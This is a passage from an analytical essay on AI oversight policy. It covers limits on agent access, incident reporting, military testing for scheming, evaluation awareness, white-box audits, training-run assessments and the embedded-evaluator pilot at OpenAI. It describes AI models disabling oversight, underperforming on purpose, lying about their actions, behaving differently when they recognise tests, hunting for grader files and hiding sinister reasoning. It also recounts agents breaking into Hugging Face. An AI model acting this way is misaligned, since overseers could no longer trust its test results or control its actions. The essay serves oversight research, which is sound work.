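The agent still needs permission to act on what it can access. It may read the data and draft a schedule, but an engineer must approve the draft before it takes effect. It is not allowed to alter its own activity logs. Its requests for wider access go to a separate security team, since a persuasive system might talk a busy engineer into agreeing.

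Suppose the agent has learned to cut costs above all else and treats a remote district as too expensive to supply. It could black out the district if it had access to the switches, but under these limits it can only draft a bad schedule, which the engineer should reject. This protection depends on the engineer reading each schedule closely, which they may stop doing after approving two hundred sound ones in a row.

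The limits also make the agent less useful. When a storm brings down a power line, the agent might work out how to rebalance the grid before an engineer finishes reading the alarm, but it is not allowed to act. After a costly blackout, managers will be tempted to let it make small adjustments on its own, and then larger ones.

Stix and colleagues doubt that the levers will last in the long run, because competition pushes organisations to loosen them. The US military already shows how this might happen. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, quote a January 2026 memo in which Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Law could protect the levers in some sectors. If every grid operator had to keep its agents away from the switches, none would lose business by doing so, but no such law binds rival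 armies.

Competition is also fierce in AI research, where developers already use their own systems heavily. In June 2026, the team published Apollo Research's *A Loss of Control Threat Map for AI Research and Development* (2026) to help people reason about how this use might lead to a loss of control, for instance if a system passed its misalignment on to its successors. The map assumes three conditions:

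1. A developer uses the AI system to automate some or all of its AI research.
2. The system is highly capable, though it may still make mistakes or get caught.
3. The system is misaligned and inclined to scheme.

The map covers only cases in which the AI itself carries out the harmful actions. Because it assumes the AI is misaligned, a developer can use it to decide where to put safeguards but not to judge how likely they are to be needed. Apollo has asked readers to suggest missing safeguards and plans to develop the map further.

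### Reporting incidents

Limits on access will sometimes fail, and a government can respond only to failures it hears about. Ortega (2025), in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, proposed legally requiring American developers to report them. Before releasing a frontier system to the public, a developer would write a "national security case", which uses test results to support a structured argument that the system does not pose an unacceptable threat. Any later event that weakened a claim in the case would count as an incident.

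Suppose a developer has claimed that its model cannot help someone without cyber expertise attack critical infrastructure, but then discovers the model guiding a user through an attack on an electricity substation. The developer would have to notify a government agency within 24 hours. The agency would coordinate any emergency response, investigate the cause with some access to the model's internal workings, and could order all relevant developers to strengthen their safeguards.

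Ortega borrowed these rules from industries where an accident could kill thousands. American nuclear plants must report incidents, including near misses, within one to 24 hours, depending on their severity. In 2024, one plant reported that a secondary containment system had not been working for eight hours, although there was no sign of a meltdown. Laboratories must report the escape of a genetically engineered organism within 24 hours, and airlines must report accidents immediately. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the nuclear regulator stationed at least two inspectors at every plant. These regulators can list most reportable events in advance because they know how a reactor or an aircraft engine should behave. Nobody can write such a list for a frontier model, so Ortega would have each developer define its own incidents through the claims it makes.

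That gives developers a reason to claim as little as possible. Ortega recognises this and suggests that the agency could insist on broad claims, such as that a system poses no unacceptable cyber risk. But its staff would then have to judge whether an event weakens a very general claim. This brings back much of the vagueness Ortega criticises in the OECD's definition of a serious AI hazard, which depends on whether an event "could plausibly lead to" serious harm. The agency could avoid both problems by writing a standard list of specific claims for every developer to defend.

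The proposal also covers only systems that the public can already use. A month later, Apollo's report on internal deployment argued that some of the worst dangers arise before public release. Ortega notes that developers could write national security cases for internal use too. That extension looks essential after the Hugging Face break-in, which happened during a test.

### Testing what the military buys

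Governments can also set conditions when they buy AI. Apollo Research's *Assurance of Frontier AI Built for National Security* (2025) details the team's advice that US defence and intelligence agencies should test for scheming in the AI they buy. The tests would look for eight behaviours, including disabling oversight, deliberately underperforming, sabotaging a task and lying about what the model has done. Testers would also run control evaluations, in case a model schemed undetected.

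Testing would start in a controlled environment and move to realistic but low-stakes work with unclassified information. A model that behaved well could advance to more sensitive work, and one that caused concern would go back for further inspection. Agencies would decide beforehand which results were acceptable. Until new official guidance was ready, they could write acceptable failure rates into contracts for prototypes. The team made the same case in *Keep AI Testing Defense-Worthy*, an op-ed for *Lawfare*. According to Apollo Research, the op-ed distinguished between what a model can do and whether it does so reliably, and argued that better testing need not mean more red tape.

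An acceptable failure rate is hard to verify. If a model passes 300 independent trials without scheming, testers can be 95% confident that it schemes in fewer than about 1% of such cases. To bring that figure down to one in 10,000, they would need about 30,000 trials without scheming. Both estimates apply to real use only if the model behaves the same way there, and a model that can tell when it is being tested may not. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) adds that a system that has learned the wrong goal can look perfect in testing if that goal happens to produce the right behaviour there. If a targeting system has learned to pick the wrong targets, making it more capable may only make it better at finding them. The control evaluations are therefore the most valuable part of Apollo's proposal, because they do not depend on detecting that a model is scheming or has the wrong goal.

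In section 1533 of the defence authorization act that became law in December 2025, Congress ordered the defence department to set up a team to develop a standard way to assess AI models. The team has until June 2027 to finish the framework, and the department has until January 2028 to assess its major systems. Basumallik and colleagues point out that developers release new frontier models many times a year, so the framework may be out of date by the time it is finished. The act counts a system as "major" only if at least 500 people in the department use it each year, which could exclude a powerful system that a few commanders use for the most sensitive decisions.

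Section 1535 creates a committee of senior officials to prepare for AI more advanced than any that exists today, including artificial general intelligence. Lawfare notes that the act does not define that term. The committee must consider how humans could override such systems, but the text in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025) does not mention scheming or misalignment. Congress gave the committee no staff or budget of its own. It was due to be set up by April 2026, but at the end of June Basumallik and colleagues found no public sign of it. Senator Jim Banks had written to Hegseth in March asking for a briefing on the department's plans.

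Apollo Research's influence on the act is undocumented. Apollo wrote that Section 1533 "closely reflects" one of its priorities, but did not claim to have shaped it. Before Apollo sent its advice, the White House had told the department in its AI Action Plan to improve its testing of AI. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation says in *Five AI Policy Wins in the NDAA* that it helped keep Section 1533 in the act during the final negotiations.

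There is no record of officials using the *Playbook* either. SB 53, the Code of Practice and a Senate bill on AI risk evaluation all referred to loss of control before the *Playbook* appeared. Apollo's threat map also cites an Illinois bill, Banks's letter and debates in the House of Lords, all from 2026, but only as evidence that the subject has reached legislators. Apollo does not say that any of them uses its three degrees of loss of control. The defence committee must report to Congress by 31 January 2027 and publish the unclassified part, which will show whether the department has used the three degrees.

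## How much must outside evaluators be allowed to see?

Most of the safeguards Apollo recommends depend at some point on test results. These results are less reliable when a model can recognise that it is being tested, an ability called evaluation awareness. The problem is worst in black-box testing, where the evaluator sees only the model's inputs and outputs. In white-box testing, the evaluator can also inspect or change what happens inside the model.

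Apollo has long preferred white-box testing and contributed to the joint research for *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024). The problem has since become more pressing because models more often recognize that they are being tested. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reports that awareness rose from 1–2% in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 20.6% in some experimental models. Models also searched for files with names like "grader.py" during tests.

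### What a black-box test misses

Apollo's governance side made the case for deeper access in a May 2026 memo with AVERI, an institute that works on auditing AI companies. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) draws first on Apollo's joint project with OpenAI, in which researchers edited the chain of thought of OpenAI's o3 model. When they removed passages in which o3 speculated about being in a test, its rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such passages, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. A tester who relied on the original 13.2% would have missed almost half of the covert behaviour that appeared after the passages were removed.

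This is good evidence that awareness changes behaviour, because the researchers altered the reasoning itself. But it covers only one model, and altering a model's reasoning might also affect its behaviour in other ways.

Evaluators need to see more than a model's reasoning if the model can recognise a test without mentioning it. Anthropic looked for this unspoken awareness in its Mythos Preview model by examining activations, the values a model computes internally while producing its output. It used a probe, which is a simple detector built by comparing the activations from contrasting prompts, and a tool that translated activations into words. Anthropic found unspoken awareness at a rate of 6.5%, compared with 0.8% for awareness the model put into words. A later translation tool showed signs of unspoken awareness 16% of the time. When Anthropic suppressed the internal patterns linked to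 awareness in Mythos Preview and an earlier model, Opus 4.6, certain kinds of misbehaviour increased somewhat.

Apollo concludes that evaluators must assume that models are always aware of being tested and that this awareness materially affects every black-box result. The figures support a weaker claim, but an evaluator who cannot tell which results were affected has reason to distrust them all.

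The memo makes three recommendations:

1. **A minimum standard of access.** Evaluators should get the raw chain of thought, the ability to train the model further (fine-tuning), versions with weaker safety restrictions, all relevant tools, and the activations.
2. **Steering.** If a company can make its model less aware of being in a test, outside evaluators should be able to do the same.
3. **Parity.** Outsiders should get whatever kinds of access the company's own evaluators relied on, unless the company can show that they don't need it or that an alternative works as well.

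The less restricted versions matter because safety training may hide a tendency to deceive without removing it. For the same reason, Apollo wants activations available by default whenever anyone can reasonably suspect a model is underperforming on purpose.

Access requirements for outside evaluators could build on Europe's Code of Practice. Appendix 3.1 requires rigorous evaluations, and Appendix 3.2 methods that minimise the risk of a model deceiving its testers. Under Appendix 3.4, "adequate access" for a company's own evaluators includes chains of thought and, as appropriate, activations. Apollo suggests that official guidelines on Appendix 3.5 should define state-of-the-art access, and that US defence procurement rules could serve a similar purpose. The argument for giving outsiders the same access as employees is persuasive, since it would be odd if a rigorous test required activations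 when employees ran it but not when outsiders did.

However, parity doesn't help if a company has never built a steering tool to share, and a company that examines its own models lazily sets a low standard for everyone else. This makes the minimum standard the most important of the three recommendations. It is also the hardest to obtain, because it exposes valuable secrets. The memo suggests isolated testing environments but leaves the details to researchers.

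### From the finished model to its training

Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026), which Apollo filed under science rather than governance, explains why an evaluator with full access to a finished model may still be too late to detect scheming. A finished model can hide its scheming only if it misbehaves solely when its developers cannot catch it and its reasoning is too obscure to show what it would do in other circumstances. A model might acquire both traits during training, so earlier checkpoints, the copies that developers save along the way, might still show it scheming clumsily or in plain language.

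Apollo proposes three kinds of assessment, which expose different secrets:

- **Checkpoint evaluations** test the saved copies. In the simplest version, the developer runs a fixed set of tests and returns the transcripts. Apollo thinks companies can start on this immediately.
- **Data inspections** examine the examples, tasks and rewards that shaped the model. They can reveal whether training rewarded scheming, which a test on a checkpoint cannot. A pilot could use an old training run, or only the data between two neighbouring checkpoints that behave differently.
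- **Process reviews** examine a log of what the developers noticed during training and how they responded.

The last of these matters because repeated corrections can hide a problem, which is easy to overlook. Suppose developers notice sinister reasoning in a model and add training examples with more pleasant reasoning. The sinister reasoning returns in another form, so they do it again, ten times in all. Each correction is sensible, but together they may have taught the model to make its reasoning look harmless. Evaluators would find nothing by testing the finished model, but could see all ten corrections in the log.

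Developers can keep bulk data confidential by leaving it on their own machines. An algorithmic trick that fits in a sentence is harder to protect, because an evaluator who has learned it cannot unlearn it. Apollo relies on non-disclosure agreements to protect such tricks. Unlike tests before release, these assessments can run alongside training, so they need not delay a product.

Apollo's researchers are "very uncertain" whether scheming is easier to detect during training, and say that nobody has yet seen a schemer emerge in the wild. It is also unknown how many corrections are too many. Evaluators could therefore compare the records from the first process reviews, but could not yet grade them.

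Apollo gained a more concrete argument in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Two outside evaluators, including METR, later helped investigate the break-in. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests on the final checkpoint could not have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier in development. Risk also depends on the controls around a model, and tests of the model alone cannot check these controls, including whether the company's monitors cover every use.

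Apollo is right about the timing, but evaluators inside OpenAI might not have foreseen the break-in. They could at least have examined the barriers around the evaluation and asked who was watching the agents.

### The September pledges and Apollo's principles

As details of the attack emerged, Anthropic said it would bring in outside evaluators. On 12 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) welcomed both pledges but warned that they might achieve little if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if companies ignored their findings.

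Under Apollo's principles, a developer makes specific safety claims and the embedded evaluators try to verify or disprove them. In a companion post, Apollo Research narrowed the subject from scheming in general to subversion, meaning a model's attempts to undermine its own alignment and controls or those of its successors. A developer should be able to support four claims:

1. Training did not give the model an incentive for subversion.
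2. Strong tests suggest that the model has no tendency towards it.
3. The model never attempted it during internal use.
4. Monitoring would detect subversive reasoning.

These claims are much easier to check than a general assurance that a model is safe, but some are less secure than others. The absence of recorded attempts supports the third claim only if the fourth is true, and the fourth is becoming harder to support as reasoning grows less readable. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (Jotautaitė, 2026) developed the point with six further claims about whether a company would notice an agent subverting its monitor and disclose the incident properly. Companies build these monitors from their own internal models, so the monitors may need checking too.

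Apollo published the four claims and announced its OpenAI pilot in its own name. The governance team's memo helped prepare the argument, but embedded evaluation is a company-wide project that draws heavily on Apollo's scientists.

Like Apollo, the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of testing and research organisations, has set conditions. On 18 September, more than 100 people signed its open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They signed in a personal capacity and include the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and Daniel Kokotajlo, Apollo's mission director. They want companies to host several evaluators with different expertise, give them direct access to the board, and protect them from retaliation over unflattering findings.

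Three days later, the Oxford-founded research organisation GovAI published *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a paper on how to design these arrangements. It recommends starting with the monitoring of internal agents, the agents' security controls and permissions, and alignment. Apollo's four claims are mainly about alignment and monitoring. They barely cover permissions, the area where Apollo's *Playbook* is most useful.

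| | Forum letter | GovAI | Apollo's pilot at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Equal to that of senior staff who do comparable risk assessments | Employee-like access to systems, staff and documents | Selected models, records and staff |
| Duration | No fixed term | Continuous | Four months |
| Reports | Public, after time-limited redaction on narrow grounds | Detailed, at least quarterly | Two public reports, after redaction |

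### Inside OpenAI

OpenAI announced pilots with four organisations on 16 November: Apollo; METR; Transluce, which studies the behaviour of AI models; and Goodfire, which studies their internal workings. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes arrangements that include conflict disclosures, cooling-off periods and a process for resolving disputes. Apollo's six evaluators were to examine the four claims in two stages. For the first stage, OpenAI offered selected public and unreleased models, checkpoints, training data, records of interventions, and monitoring systems and the behaviour they had flagged. It also offered access to researchers who could explain this material.

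In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Apollo's terms for two reports. One will cover training incentives, and the other will cover evaluations, internal use and whether monitoring would detect subversion. OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

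The rules for interviews are tighter. Apollo cannot publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo may report the refusal. For example, if an engineer mentioned that a monitor had been switched off for a week, and Apollo had no attestation or log to support this, readers would learn only that OpenAI had declined to confirm something and how this limited Apollo's conclusions.

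Apollo calls its right to describe such limits "meta-transparency". The right is valuable because a report that discloses a gap is much less likely to mislead, but disclosure doesn't provide the missing information.

Critics said these terms fell short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety group Nightingale, said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the assessors had very narrow access and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee OpenAI has not pre-approved approaches Apollo's team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. This is a serious obstacle because the people most worth hearing from may be those managers would not have chosen.

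Tomek Korbak, a former OpenAI safety researcher, called the September pledge "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to retreat from quietly. OpenAI had fired Korbak and two colleagues, Wang and Mikita Balesni, in October. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, the three had already urged the company to keep its promise. They are not neutral, because they have a dispute with OpenAI and Balesni was a founding member of Apollo. But Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation and knew from experience what outside investigators need.

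OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and a senior staff member described the access as deep and the tools as among OpenAI's most sensitive. Mowshowitz sensibly argues that OpenAI deserves credit for letting in capable evaluators when nobody forced it to, but that the pilot does not meet Altman's commitment. Transluce is part of the programme, and its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* supports that judgement by saying that Transluce's access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access.

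In early December, the disagreement spread to Apollo itself when Alex Meinke, its head of research, said OpenAI had interpreted the scope as "one part of one model's training". Apollo had earlier said that even the announced terms did not meet its standards for a credible embedded evaluation, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, replied that Meinke's statement mischaracterised the initial access OpenAI intended to give, and objected to an attempt to influence decisions during talks. The talks were continuing as of 5 December.

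Chen's answer leaves open how much Apollo will eventually see. If Meinke's description is accurate, Apollo could test the first claim for one part of one model's training, but would learn little about the other three claims. Nightingale also judged the access insufficient for the claims Apollo was supposed to assess.

### Do findings change anything?

Better access will achieve little if companies can ignore what evaluators find. *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, a November 2026 study from Harvard's Belfer Center, examined 449 evaluation reports published since March 2023. It identified 179 findings that met its criteria for significant risk. For 154 of these (86%), it found no specific and proportionate company response on the public record. Of a larger set of 211 findings, 40 had some documented effect on policy, but only one led to binding action.

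These figures probably understate the effect of evaluations, because a company may fix a problem without announcing it or crediting the evaluator. They still show that the public cannot count on a response. The study calls for formal procedures for access, response, repair and verification, like those in aviation or drug regulation.

A defender of Apollo could reply that legislators need evidence before they can act, and that Apollo has said since 2024 that evaluations alone are not enough. Its researchers also say they have focused on voluntary assessments of training because they don't expect a legal mandate in time. That is a reasonable excuse for starting without a law, but it is less reassuring when companies cite voluntary evaluation as a reason not to have one. Faisal reports that OpenAI has resisted publicly led oversight, arguing that the US government lacks the expertise, and has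 offered third-party evaluators as an alternative. The AI Evaluator Forum letter rejects that substitution and treats embedded evaluation as a complement to broader oversight.

### Can Apollo be independent?

Apollo needs the cooperation of the companies it judges. It also has an interest in laws that require outside testing, and it sells a monitoring product called Watcher while proposing standards for other companies' monitors. A sceptic could suspect it of creating demand for its own software if it found OpenAI's monitoring inadequate, or of protecting future work if it found the monitoring excellent.

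Bak-Coleman's *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026) makes a broader version of this objection against the Forum's members, without naming Apollo. He traces shared donors and staff who move between AI companies, charities and evaluators, and asks whether the public would trust a similar arrangement among oil companies. His follow-up, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), argues that the Forum's detailed standard for independence misses pending job offers and cannot deal with the hope of future access.

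That hope puts pressure on Apollo, which wants the pilot to lead to something larger. Meinke's public complaint is some evidence that Apollo has not given in to it, since a more timid evaluator would have kept quiet. But one complaint about access does not show how Apollo would handle an embarrassing finding about a model.

Apollo's published norms offer some protection. Apollo says it recuses anyone with a financial interest in an organisation from evaluating that organisation, and that it refuses work that would misrepresent its results. Recusal works for an employee who owns shares, but it cannot work for revenue from Watcher, because the whole company has that interest. Apollo's mission directors don't remove the conflict either, since they sit on the board of the company that sells Watcher.

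Under the Forum letter's stricter test, an embedded evaluator should have no other significant commercial business with the companies it assesses. Apollo could meet this test by refusing to sell Watcher to any developer it evaluates. Transluce has gone further on fees by taking no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, although OpenAI covers computing costs. Few evaluators can afford to work for free indefinitely. An industry levy could pay them regardless of their findings, but Apollo would still be judging other companies' monitors while selling its own.
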